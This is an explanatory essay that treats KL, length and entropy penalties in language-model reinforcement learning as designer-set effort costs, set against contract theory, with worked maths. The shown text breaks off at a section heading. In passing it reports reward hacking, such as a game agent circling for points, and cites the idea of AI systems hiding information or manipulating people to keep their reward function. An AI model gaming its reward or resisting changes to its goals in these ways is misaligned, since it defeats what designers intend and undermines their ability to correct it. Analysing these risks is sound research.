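# KL penalties, length penalties and entropy bonuses as incentive costs set by the designer

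## What separates a training reward from a wage

Developers of large language models usually finish training with a stage of reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt several times, a program scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Pushed hard enough, this process tends to make answers needlessly long or too similar, or to make them exploit a quirk in the scoring. Developers therefore often add incentive costs to the objective. A KL penalty grows as the model moves away from its version before this stage. A length penalty grows with the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An entropy bonus rewards randomness in the answers, which has much the same effect as penalizing predictability.

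In contract theory, the branch of economics about paying people whose work the payer cannot watch, the worker's own cost of effort helps explain why pay rises with results, why it often rises less than one for one, and why some workers get more than it would have taken to hire them. A learning algorithm has no such cost, since it does not get tired or prefer leisure to work. The designer adds a cost through KL penalties, length penalties and entropy bonuses, and chooses its size.

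### Paying for effort

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the standard model, in which a principal wants work done and an agent does it. The agent picks an action, which has an effort cost and makes some outcomes more likely than others. The principal sees the outcome but never the action (economists call this hidden action or hidden effort), so the contract has to tie payments to outcomes. The agent ends up with the payment minus the effort cost, and the principal with the value of the outcome minus the payment. The payment cancels when the two are added, so it only divides between them the value the work created beyond its cost.

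The contract must satisfy two constraints. The participation constraint requires that the agent expect at least as much as they could get elsewhere. Holmstrom's *Lecture Slides* (2016) includes this constraint by having the agent accept or reject the principal's offer before work starts. Limited liability requires that no payment fall below zero, so an employer cannot fine a worker for a bad result. Rent is whatever the agent receives beyond the least they would have accepted. In Dütting and colleagues' worked example, the principal's best contract pays 2.5 on average for an action that costs the agent 2, so the agent's rent is 0.5.

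Most of the theory's main ideas show up in a very simple contract. Suppose output equals effort *e* plus luck that averages out to zero, and the principal pays a fixed sum *a* plus a share *b* of output. Effort costs the agent *c·e²/2*, so each further unit of effort hurts more than the one before. The agent expects

*a + b·e − c·e²/2*

One more unit of effort brings in *b* and costs *c·e*. The agent keeps going until the two are equal, which gives

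*e = b/c*

The share *b* is the incentive power of the contract, so a low-powered contract has a small *b*. The fixed sum *a* gets the agent to take the job but has no effect on how hard they work afterwards.

If a unit of output is worth one dollar and *c* is 0.01, then with *b* = 1 the agent produces 100 units at a personal cost of 50 dollars. That leaves 50 dollars to share, the most any level of effort can leave. With *b* = 0.5 the agent produces 50 units at a cost of 12.50 dollars, which leaves 37.50 dollars. The incentive scheme has created a gap between what the agent does and what would be best, which economists call a distortion.

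With *b* = 1 the agent keeps all the output, so the principal gains only by making *a* negative, which means charging for the job in advance. Economists call this selling the firm to the agent, but an agent without savings cannot pay in advance. If *a* cannot fall below zero, and the agent would accept any pay that covers the cost of the effort, the principal does best with *b* = 0.5. The principal then keeps 25 dollars, and the agent receives 25 for effort that cost 12.50. Half of the agent's pay is rent, and the principal gives up half the output to keep that rent from being larger.

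Risk is another reason to weaken an incentive. A cautious worker dislikes pay that depends on luck, and Holmstrom derives the best share as *1/(1 + ρσ²c)*, where *σ²* is the variance of the luck and *ρ* measures the worker's dislike of risk. The noisier the measure, the weaker the incentive should be. Holmstrom also gives a reason that applies even when the worker doesn't mind risk. A teacher can cover a hundred topics, but the school has only class grades and a standardised exam to judge by. Past some point, a larger bonus for exam results only leads to more teaching to the test.

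### Training on a reward

In machine learning, the policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt. The reference policy, written π0, is the same model before reinforcement learning. The proxy reward *r* is the score used in training, often the output of a second neural network that developers have fitted to people's preferences between pairs of responses. The true value *V* is what the designer wants from a response. Nobody can compute *V* directly, so experimenters substitute a stronger reward model, called the "gold" reward. Reward hacking means raising *r* in ways that leave *V* unchanged or reduce it.

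In each round of training, the policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses that scored above the average slightly more probable and those below it slightly less probable, with a stronger push the further a score is from the average. The updated policy generates the next batch. The policy is not given an ideal answer to copy, but over many rounds it becomes more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

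*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) maps alignment onto contract theory. The provider of the reward model is the principal, the language model is the agent, the response is the outcome, and the reward function is the contract. The match is closer than it first looks in one respect, because Holmstrom points out that choosing an effort level is mathematically the same as choosing a probability distribution over outcomes, and a policy is such a distribution. It is looser in another, because a policy has nothing like hidden effort. The designer can read off the probability of any response and draw as many samples as the budget allows, but cannot see how good each response really is.

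### The reward function as an incomplete contract

The reading of a reward function as a contract owes most to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). A complete contingent contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one, because drafters fail to foresee things, drafting takes time and money, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that each obstacle has a counterpart in reward design, since designers overlook side effects, engineering is expensive, and nobody yet knows how to make a learning algorithm pursue some goals. They call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

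"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" borrows an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot is trained to carry boxes across an empty room, with a reward for each box. When it is put to work, a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, although the contract never mentioned vases, because breaking it might mean paying for it, losing the job, or feeling ashamed. Much of what a wage seems to achieve therefore comes from the law and custom that fill gaps in the contract, and a training reward has no such support.

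A human agent arrives with personal interests and needs a reason to put the principal's first, whereas an AI system gets its goal from the designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the designer and the system can still be at odds, because the system gets only the stated reward. Once training has begun, any difference between that reward and what people value works like a conflict of interest. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finish the race.

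In *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) name conflicting objectives and dispersed information as the two basic ingredients of incentive theory. In an ordinary job, the conflict exists before the contract, and the contract reduces it. In training, the reward function introduces the conflict. Selling the firm to the agent would still solve the problem, and for Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield this would mean giving the machine the true human utility function, *V*. A worker may be too poor or too risk-averse to buy the firm, whereas the obstacle in training is that nobody can write *V* down.

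The comparison has since become common. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes value alignment as what economists, lawyers and political scientists call a principal-agent problem, and lists incomplete contracting among the frameworks that draw on it.

People on AI-safety forums have argued at length about how much anyone can learn from principal-agent economics. The economist Robin Hanson held that anyone who expects AI agents to differ radically from the agents in the large existing literature bears the burden of argument. Sceptics replied that the literature's models are brittle, that they hardly ever include an agent more capable than its principal, and that their agents work for pay, which AI systems mostly do not. Much of the dispute concerned future systems that might gather wealth and influence of their own. One suggestion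 from the debate fits training better, which is to treat the contract as a metaphor for a designer directly setting what the system is motivated to do. No court has to enforce such a contract, because the training algorithm applies the reward to every response.

### What a reward lacks

An employer spends money on wages, but a training reward is only a number, and raising it from 7 to 70 costs nothing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) defines the overseer of training as caring about the behaviour that rewards produce, with no direct interest in the rewards themselves. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' designer maximises users' expected utility without subtracting the rewards given. Training does cost money, but the amount depends on how many responses the model generates and scores, not on how high the scores are.

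A policy also cannot decline the contract, because the algorithm updates its parameters whatever the reward function looks like. There is therefore no participation constraint, and the fixed sum *a* serves no purpose. Adding 5 points to every response's reward leaves the differences between responses, and so the training pressure, unchanged. For the same reason, limited liability loses most of its meaning. Wang and colleagues restrict rewards to a range from 0 to some bound *B* and compare this to the limits on payments in a contract. But the floor at zero offers no protection, because the designer could shift the whole scale without effect. Only the width of the range matters, and they limit it to restrain reward hacking.

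A capable enough system might in effect be able to refuse, which would give it something like an outside option. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider AI systems that hide information or manipulate people to keep their current reward function, and suggest that designers might have to "buy out" such a system before changing its goal. This depends on the system foreseeing its own retraining and acting on that, which goes well beyond the plain update loop.

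Paying an AI agent to do a job is a different subject, and there the payments can be literal. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) assumes that AI agents maximise the user's payment minus the cost of the task, and notes that this rests partly on conflating agents with the companies that provide them. Companies have electricity bills and can decline customers. *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a 2026 paper on contracts for long-lived personal assistants, adds the condition that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. A training reward automatically meets a version of that condition, because it reshapes the policy.

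Finally, acting takes no effort from the policy. Writing a careful proof is no harder on a model than writing a joke of the same length. The developer pays for the computation, but the training objective doesn't include it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, would dispute part of this. They give their AI agent a fixed budget of resources, because all computation is finite, and let it divide the budget among many dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. They prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal amount into the dimensions that the evaluation misses, and that the overall result falls short of the ideal.

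This scarcity is real, since a model with a limit on the length of its answer has to divide its tokens among different uses. But a budget works differently from a price. The worker with effort *b/c* works more when *b* goes up, whereas an agent with a fixed budget always spends all of it, and the rewards only determine how it is divided. If the evaluation alone drove the agent, multiplying the reward on every dimension by ten would not change the division. Wang and Huang assume that the agent has also partly absorbed the principal's real objective. In their model, a tenfold reward would outweigh that objective, because only the reward grows.

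### Why a reward by itself has no power

The same reasoning applies to any reward function. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response *y*. The expected reward is

*J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y)*

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Now multiply every reward by 10. The new expected reward is *Σ π(y)·10·r(y)*, which is *10·J(π)*. If some policy π* was best before, then *J(π*) ≥ J(π)* for every other policy π, and therefore *10·J(π*) ≥ 10·J(π)*. So π* is still best. The argument works for any positive multiplier, a thousandth or a million.

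Without a KL penalty or entropy bonus, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or spreads it among responses that tie for the top. If two responses score 2 and 2.01, it chooses the second with certainty, just as it would if they scored 2 and 200. A designer who distrusts the proxy reward therefore cannot make the policy rely on it less by scaling it down.

In the linear contract, multiplying the worker's share *b* by ten produces ten times the effort, but only if the cost of effort *c* stays fixed. If *c* also rises tenfold, *b/c* is unchanged, and so is effort. Incentive power is always a ratio between what the scheme pays and some cost that the scheme does not change. A training reward with no KL penalty, length penalty or entropy bonus has no such cost to be compared with.

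The proof concerns the best policy, which no actual training run reaches, and the scale of the reward can matter during training. Larger rewards produce larger parameter steps, so multiplying the reward by ten acts much like multiplying the learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step) by ten. With larger rewards, a run that stops after a fixed number of steps will have moved the parameters further. In this sense, stopping early is an unstated penalty on moving the parameters. Developers often remove most of the effect of scale by dividing the scores by their spread within each batch or by using optimisers that rescale the steps.

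When the objective includes a penalty, scaling the rewards can change the best policy too. Suppose the objective is *J(π) − C(π)*, where *C* is a penalty that depends on the policy. Multiplying the rewards by 10 gives *10·J(π) − C(π)*, which ranks policies exactly as *J(π) − C(π)/10* does, so it has the same effect on the ranking as dividing the penalty by 10. For example, suppose a reference policy gives a terse answer 80 per cent of the time and a detailed one 20 per cent, the rewards are 1 and 2, and the KL penalty has weight β = 1. The best policy then gives the detailed answer about 40 per cent of the time, because each reference probability is multiplied by *exp(r/β)* and then rescaled. With rewards of 10 and 20, it gives the detailed answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the detailed answer under either reward function.

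A KL penalty can count as an effort cost even though it is zero when the policy stays as it was and grows with movement in any direction, because what matters is the marginal cost of further change. Holmstrom complains of papers that dismiss incentive models for assuming that people dislike work, and notes that the results also hold for someone who enjoys working up to a point, as long as the principal needs more work than that.

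A more serious difference is who sets the cost. The employer can't choose the worker's *c* and chooses *b* in light of it. With a penalty, the designer chooses both the reward and the cost. Doubling the reward is equivalent to halving β, so the designer has only the ratio of reward to penalty to set.

Contract theory recommends weak incentives when performance is poorly measured. For a policy, that would mean a large β, the weight on the KL penalty, when the proxy reward is unreliable. Employers use weak incentives in such cases to protect the work that the measure misses, and it is not obvious that a KL penalty protects the same things. Economists also advise a principal to accept some lost output if that reduces the agent's rent, the pay beyond what the agent needs to take the job. An employer might, for example, settle for 50 units of effort when 100 were possible. This advice seems harder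 to apply to training, because a designer who pays nothing for rewards appears to have no rent to save.

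## The KL penalty as a cost of changing behaviour

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers use a KL penalty because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit errors in the reward model. The reference policy is often a version of the model already trained to imitate good example answers. The penalty mathematically resembles an effort cost, and in one simple case it matches the linear contract exactly. It is less clear what the cost represents.

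### Measuring change in nats

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π0 it is

*KL(π, π0) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π0(y))*

where the sum runs over all possible responses and the logarithm is the natural one. The ratio π(y)/π0(y) is how many times likelier a response has become. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, weighting each response by how often the policy now gives it. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

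The reference policy is again one that gives a terse answer 80 per cent of the time and a detailed one 20 per cent. If training brings the split to 50–50, the detailed answer becomes 2.5 times as likely (logarithm 0.916) and the terse one 0.625 times as likely (logarithm −0.470). The KL divergence from the reference is the average of these logarithms under the new policy, or 0.223 nats. For a policy that always gave the detailed answer, it would be log 5, or 1.609 nats.

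That last figure follows a general rule. Making a policy always do something that the reference policy does with probability *p* costs log(1/*p*) nats. If one answer in a hundred contains a swear word, removing those answers and leaving the rest in proportion costs 0.01 nats. If the reference policy finds a clever proof once in a thousand tries, making the trained policy find it every time costs 6.9 nats. A trick that fools the reward model would cost the same if it were equally rare. A response that the reference policy never gives would have an infinite cost. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, but that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small.

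There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training programs estimate the divergence from the responses the policy generates. For each token, the program subtracts the reference policy's log-probability from the trained policy's and multiplies the difference by the weight β. The policy usually receives one reward, at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. Small differences add up, so if each token in a 500-token response is 1 per cent more likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy, the estimated divergence is about 5 nats.

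### The best policy under a KL penalty

With the penalty, the training objective is

*E[r] − β·KL(π, π0)*

where E[r] is the expected reward and β is the charge per nat. With β = 1 and rewards of 1 for the terse answer and 2 for the detailed one, the numbers are as follows.

| Share of detailed answers | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.200 | 0 | 1.200 |
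| 30% | 1.300 | 0.028 | 1.272 |
| 40.5% | 1.405 | 0.110 | 1.295 |
| 50% | 1.500 | 0.223 | 1.277 |
| 100% | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 |

Each extra percentage point of detailed answers adds 0.01 to the expected reward. The first extra points add almost nothing to the KL penalty, but each further point adds more than the last, and the amount added grows without limit as the share nears 100 per cent. The best share is where one more point would add as much to the penalty as to the expected reward, just as the worker in the linear contract chooses the effort at which *b = c·e*.

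It takes only a few lines to show why multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling gives the best policy for any set of responses. Call the rescaled distribution *q*, and write Z for the total that makes its probabilities add up to one:

*q(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z*

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r(y) = β·log(q(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z*. Putting this into the objective cancels π0 and leaves

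*E[r] − β·KL(π, π0) = β·log Z − β·KL(π, q)*

The policy does not affect log Z. The other term is a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals *q*. So *q* is the best policy, and its objective value is β·log Z. In the example, Z is 3.652 and log Z is 1.295, the highest figure in the table.

Rewards affect *q* only through r/β. If one response scores a point more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 1.1 when β is 10, 2.7 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.5. Because 1/β sets how strongly behaviour responds to one more point of reward, it can be treated as a piece rate, the amount a worker earns for each unit produced.

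### An exact match with the linear contract

Suppose a response is just a number *x*. The reference policy draws it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is *b·x*. The density of the reference distribution is proportional to exp(−x²/2). Multiplying it by exp(b·x/β) and completing the square gives

*exp(−(x − b/β)²/2)*

times a constant. The best policy is therefore another normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean is *e = b/β*. Its divergence from the reference policy is *e²/2*, so the objective is *b·e − β·e²/2*, which comes to *b²/(2β)* at the best policy.

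Although the policy could take any shape, its best choice is to shift the whole bell curve without changing its shape, so a single number, *e*, describes the change. Leaving out the fixed sum, the worker in the linear contract maximised *b·e − c·e²/2*, chose *e = b/c* and ended up with *b²/(2c)*. With *c = β*, the policy's problem is identical. If *b* is 1 and β is 0.5, the policy's mean moves to 2, the divergence is 2 nats, and the penalty cancels 1 of the 2 points of expected reward.

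The cost coefficient *c* equals *β* only when the reference policy has variance 1. If its variance is *s²*, moving the mean by *e* adds *e²/(2s²)* nats of KL, and the cost coefficient becomes *β/s²*. If the reference policy has twice the standard deviation, the mean therefore moves four times as far under the same β. Designers usually set one β for all prompts, but a model may answer some prompts in many different ways and others almost always in the same way. The same β then sets a low cost of effort on the varied prompts and a high one on the rest.

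With other distributions, the KL penalty is not quadratic. When a model chooses between terse and detailed answers, raising 1/β from 1 to 2 increases the share of detailed answers from 40 to 65 per cent, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 10 points, because the share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, mention that Bai and colleagues found that expected reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training on human feedback, and say that their own theory does not yet explain this. The normal distribution may help explain it. In the example above, expected reward is exactly *b·√(2·KL)*. For small moves along the best path, something similar holds for any reference policy, with the spread of its rewards in place of *b*. This does not explain a whole training run,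 but it suggests that the quadratic effort cost is a fair first approximation.

### Where the likeness fails

In the linear contract, a worker who gets no share of output does nothing, whereas a policy that gets no reward keeps answering exactly as the reference policy did. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists fluency and the ability to follow instructions among what the reference policy already has. Zero cost therefore means keeping existing behaviours, many of which the designer wants to keep.

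Holmstrom (1979) assumes that the agent dislikes effort, and this cost makes the agent's objectives differ from the principal's. The KL penalty plays the opposite role, limiting the damage from a conflict that the proxy reward has introduced.

The point where the policy settles can also move. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training runs in which the KL term came to dominate the objective and the policy almost stopped changing. The remedy was to reset the reference policy, which returned the penalty to zero. The paper retains the penalty because it stabilised training and kept answers varied. Others have argued for dropping it when models learn to reason at length, because such models naturally move far from where they began.

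Resetting the reference to the trained policy weakens the KL penalty, because the next run doesn't penalise the changes already made. In the two-response example, one full run with β = 1 raises the detailed share from 20 to 40.5 per cent. A second full run, measured from the new starting point, raises it to 65 per cent, the same share that a single run with β = 0.5 would reach. In general, *k* full runs with resets between them multiply the original reference probabilities by exp(r/β) *k* times, so they end at the same policy as one run with β/*k*.

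An employer usually has to guess how hard a worker finds the job, whereas a designer sets the cost of changing behaviour by choosing β. Even so, the designer may not know the cost exactly, because the penalty that the program applies can differ from the one in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares four common ways of adding the penalty. A program can estimate the divergence with the plain log-ratio or with a less noisy variant, and can either subtract the estimate from the reward or put it in the loss, which training reduces directly by adjusting the parameters. Of the four, only subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward pushes the parameters, on average, in the direction that the formula requires.

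GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other, puts the less noisy variant in the loss. Shah and colleagues conclude that this does not optimise the stated objective. At each token, the average gradient of this term is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, from π0 to π. This is still zero when the policy matches the reference, but it grows differently as the two move apart.

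If the designer puts the plain log-ratio in the loss, its gradient averages out to zero, so it should not act as a penalty whatever the size of β, though it can still add noise. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems this way, with β from 0.05 to 1, and several runs became unstable.

An employer who makes a job harder also has to pay more to keep the worker. A designer has no participation constraint to satisfy, so doubling β requires no extra compensation and only changes the policy.

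The KL penalty also applies only during training. After deployment, the model receives no rewards and nothing compares its answers with the reference policy's, yet it keeps its trained behaviour. A worker whose pay stopped would not keep working the same way. Turner (2022) argues more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the training algorithms used on language models do not usually produce a system that wants reward. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, or in his phrase "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If he is right, a penalty that reduces the reward weakens the computations behind unusual answers rather than making the model dislike them.

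Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that training selects policies that get a lot of reward. He expects that once a system understands the world well enough, choosing whatever it thinks will score highly will tend to earn more reward than simply trying to do the task, so training would favour systems that choose this way. Turner replied that he expects policies in early and middle training to be collections of context-dependent habits, and he left open how a language model's earlier training on text would affect this. If Christiano is right, a capable policy might learn to anticipate the KL penalty and keep avoiding answers that would have incurred it, though it would have to guess which ones because it does not see the reference policy's probabilities.

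The formula for *q* holds whichever side of this argument is right, because it identifies the policy with the highest score without describing how that policy works internally. But Turner also doubts that real training reaches such optimal policies, because an agent never tries most of the available actions. The same applies to language models. If the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in a billion tries, *q* may make that answer common when its reward is high enough, but a training run will probably never sample it and so cannot reinforce it.

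### The same formula as belief updating

Korbak and colleagues think the KL penalty should be understood through Bayesian inference, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for it. In their view, the reference policy is a prior, a probability distribution held before seeing the evidence. The reward is the evidence, and *q* is the posterior that Bayes' rule produces by combining the two.

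In the two-response example, subtracting 2 from both rewards gives the terse answer a reward of −1 and the detailed one 0, without changing the best policy. We can then read exp(r) as the probability that an answer is acceptable, which is 0.37 for the terse answer and 1 for the detailed one. Suppose we draw answers from the reference policy, keep every detailed answer, and keep each terse one with probability 0.37. Of every 100 answers drawn, we keep about 29 terse and 20 detailed ones, so 40.5 per cent of the kept answers are detailed. This is exactly the best policy under the KL penalty, even though the procedure involves no training and no penalty.

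*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) builds a practical method on this equivalence. Companies offer many of the strongest models only through an interface that hides their parameters, so outsiders cannot train them by reinforcement learning. The method instead runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a small separate model to predict which will do well, and repeatedly drops weak attempts and copies strong ones. In tests on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game, it beat prompting alone, and with enough computation at run time it also beat models trained with GRPO. The researchers train the small model with β fixed at 1 and adjust the effective β afterwards.

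Moving away from the reference policy does use real resources here, because it takes extra computation each time the system runs. If the reference policy meets a yes-or-no condition with probability *p*, finding an answer that meets it takes 1/*p* draws on average. The KL divergence is log(1/*p*), so the average number of draws is exp(KL). A trained policy avoids this repeated computation, since sampling from it takes about as much computation as sampling from the reference policy.

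Korbak and colleagues support their reading with what they call a double dissociation. Maximising reward without the KL term makes a model's output degenerate into a few high-scoring texts. Methods other than reinforcement learning that bring a model close to a target distribution work about as well as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues conclude that closeness to a distribution, rather than reward maximisation, accounts for the success. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, extends the argument by showing that training on human feedback is a special case of such distribution matching.

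They also argue that the collapse onto a few texts would be a problem even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should produce varied text and show its uncertainty. The penalty would therefore be useful even when there is no reward hacking to prevent. This seems right for open-ended writing, but the argument is weaker for a request with one best answer, such as a translation. They partly concede this in a footnote, though they still see some value in keeping a full distribution there.

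*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of text, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to get it to predict what text would appear under some condition. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure, though, whether this description fits models trained on human feedback.

### The same formula as the cost of precise choice

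Economists reached the formula while trying to explain why people choose inconsistently. *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2002) models a decision maker who has to make an effort, like steadying a trembling hand, to bring about the outcome they want. The model subtracts the disutility of this effort from the value of the outcome, much as the KL penalty is subtracted from the reward. For one form of this disutility, the result is the multinomial logit, a standard model in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(value/λ) for some number λ.

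In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) model the cost of acquiring information. Their decision maker does not know how good the options are and can study them before choosing, as an employer can interview job candidates, but each unit of information costs λ. The best strategy is to choose option *i* with probability proportional to a prior weight times exp(vᵢ/λ), where vᵢ is the option's value. Substituting π0 for the prior weight, the reward for the value and β for λ gives *q*.

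The prior weights are the decision maker's average probabilities of choosing each option, so they depend on λ and on what the decision maker expected. π0 differs because the designer fixes it before training, and changing β does not affect it. The decision maker can also give a poor-looking option zero weight and never choose it, whereas the KL solution always keeps some probability on every output to which the reference policy gives positive probability.

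Some work on bounded rationality, the study of decisions under limited resources, measures the cost of changing behaviour from a fixed reference point. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality* (2010) derives a rule that weighs utility against the cost of moving away from a reference distribution. The rule reduces to ordinary utility maximisation when this cost is ignored. *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?* (Ortega, 2024) describes the divergence between initial beliefs and the final choice as a tax that reflects mental effort.

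The economic model closest to the training problem is probably the one in *An analytically solvable principal-agent model* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2023). The agent may choose any probability distribution over outcomes, and some distributions take more effort than others. The cost must stay the same when outcomes that earn the same pay are merged. The best response to a KL penalty meets this condition. If the reference policy words its terse answers in two ways, one 50 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and both score 1, the best response shrinks both probabilities by the same factor. The detailed share is still 40.5 per cent, and the total cost is unchanged.

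These readings agree on which policy is best for a given reward, reference policy and β. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves a broader equivalence. For a given prior, costly attention can produce the same choice probabilities as any model in a large standard family where people have random tastes, if the information cost has a suitable form. We therefore cannot tell from people's choices alone which explanation is true, or from a trained policy's outputs which reading is correct.

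The readings have different practical implications, especially for β. In the economic models, λ is a property of the person choosing, so a researcher would try to measure it. In the Bayesian reading, β should strictly be 1. Korbak and colleagues' derivation assumes this value and absorbs any other into the reward, so a different β amounts to giving the evidence too much or too little weight. They admit that their perspective offers little guidance on choosing such settings. The economic account of mental effort gives no reason to penalise a trained policy, because the policy does not have to think harder to differ from π0. The contract reading at least gives the designer a question they might be able to answer, which is how much harm each nat of change does.

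### The charge and the harm

κ is the true cost per nat, the harm the designer suffers for each nat by which the policy moves away from the reference. Training applies a penalty of β per nat whether or not any such harm exists.

Suppose first that the harm is real and the reward is otherwise accurate. In the normal-distribution example, let each unit of *x* be worth 1 to the designer and let κ be 0.5. The designer's gain from a policy with mean *e* is then *e − e²/4*, which reaches its maximum of 1 at *e* = 2. The policy's mean goes to 1/β, so the designer should set β = 0.5, the same as κ. The penalty then works like a pollution tax equal to the harm done, because it moves the policy to the mean that is best for the designer.

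Setting β too low is worse than setting it too high. With β = 1, twice the right value, the policy stops at *e* = 1 and the designer gains 0.75. With β = 0.25, half the right value, the policy goes to *e* = 4 and the designer gains nothing, because the harm cancels the benefit.

If κ is zero, β is only a control setting. With *b* = 1 and β = 0.5, expected reward is 2 and the penalised objective is 1, but the difference is not a loss to anybody. The designer should then judge the result by true value alone, and would want β as low as possible unless the reward becomes less accurate far from π0 or training needs the penalty to stay stable.

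Shah and colleagues list language drift, over-optimisation of the reward and forgetting of earlier skills as the problems the penalty is meant to reduce. Users would notice garbled language and forgotten skills, so these harms belong in κ, although they may not grow in proportion to the divergence. Over-optimisation comes from a flaw in the reward, and a better reward model would remove it without changing κ. *From Approximation to Emergence* also gives an algorithmic reason for the penalty, which makes it a control setting that keeps the policy within a trust region, a zone where the algorithm can safely improve it.

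The distinction matters when developers reset the reference policy. If β is only a control setting, a reset does no harm and may help training. But if κ is 0.5 and the harm depends on the distance from the original model, a reset can lead to a worse result. A first run with β = 0.5 moves the mean to 2, and the designer gains 1. After a reset, a second run moves the mean to 4, which brings the designer's total gain back to 0, even though the training objective, measured from the new starting point, rises by another 1.

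The assumption that κ is constant is itself doubtful. Removing the swear words adds 0.01 nats of KL and does no harm. Learning to give the clever proof every time adds 6.9 nats, as does learning to give an equally rare trick every time, but only the trick is bad. A single value of κ per nat can at best be right on average, for the kinds of change a particular training run tends to produce.

### Costs that no penalty term shows

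In the normal-distribution example, the unstated penalty from stopping a run early is equivalent to a particular value of β. If the actual β is zero and training adjusts only the mean, expected reward rises by *b* for each unit of the mean. Each step with learning rate η therefore adds *η·b*, and after *T* steps the mean is *η·T·b*. A full run with a KL penalty of β = 1/(η·T) would end at the same mean, so 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 are equivalent to β = 0.5.

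When a run also has a KL penalty, the penalty and early stopping both limit how far the policy moves. With β = 0.5, the same 200 steps take the mean to about 1.27, although the best policy has a mean of 2. A run trained to convergence would need β = 0.79 to reach the same mean. Two teams that report the same β may therefore have penalised change quite differently if one of them trained for longer. In a real network, stopping early is only roughly equivalent to raising β, since a parameter step of a given size may change some answers a great deal and others hardly at all.

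PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training on human feedback, adds another limit, called clipping. For each batch of answers, it compares the new probability of every token with the probability when the policy produced the batch. Once the ratio passes a set bound, often 1.2 for tokens that the algorithm is trying to encourage, increasing it more brings no further gain. Clipping measures change from the most recent policy instead of from π0. Ten updates that each reached the bound would make a token about six times as likely, so clipping slows the policy's movement away from π0 but doesn't limit the total change.

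A large enough reward outweighs any KL penalty, whereas clipping acts more like a quota on change per batch. Once a token's ratio has reached the bound in an update, making the reward ten times larger does little to move that token's probability further.

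## Length penalties as a price on output

A length penalty deducts a fixed amount of reward for every token the policy writes. If a response scores *r* and has *n* tokens, training maximises the average of

*r − λ·n*

where λ is the charge per token. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes this flat deduction at the end of a response as a common alternative to charging token by token. In one respect it is closer to a worker's effort cost than the KL penalty is, because it is zero only when the policy writes nothing. With no reward to earn, the best policy under a length penalty alone would give empty answers, much like the worker who gets no share of output.

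Many training runs use both a KL penalty and a length penalty. The best policy then multiplies each response's reference probability by *exp((r − λ·n)/β)* and renormalizes, where r is the reward, n is the number of tokens, and λ and β are the length and KL coefficients. With λ = 0.0002 and β = 0.1, adding 1,000 tokens to a response without raising its reward makes it about 7.4 times less likely.

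Developers use length penalties to offset a reward model's bias towards long answers or to save computation. The formula is the same for both purposes, but they call for different values of λ, and only the second involves a cost that somebody pays.

### Offsetting a bias towards long answers

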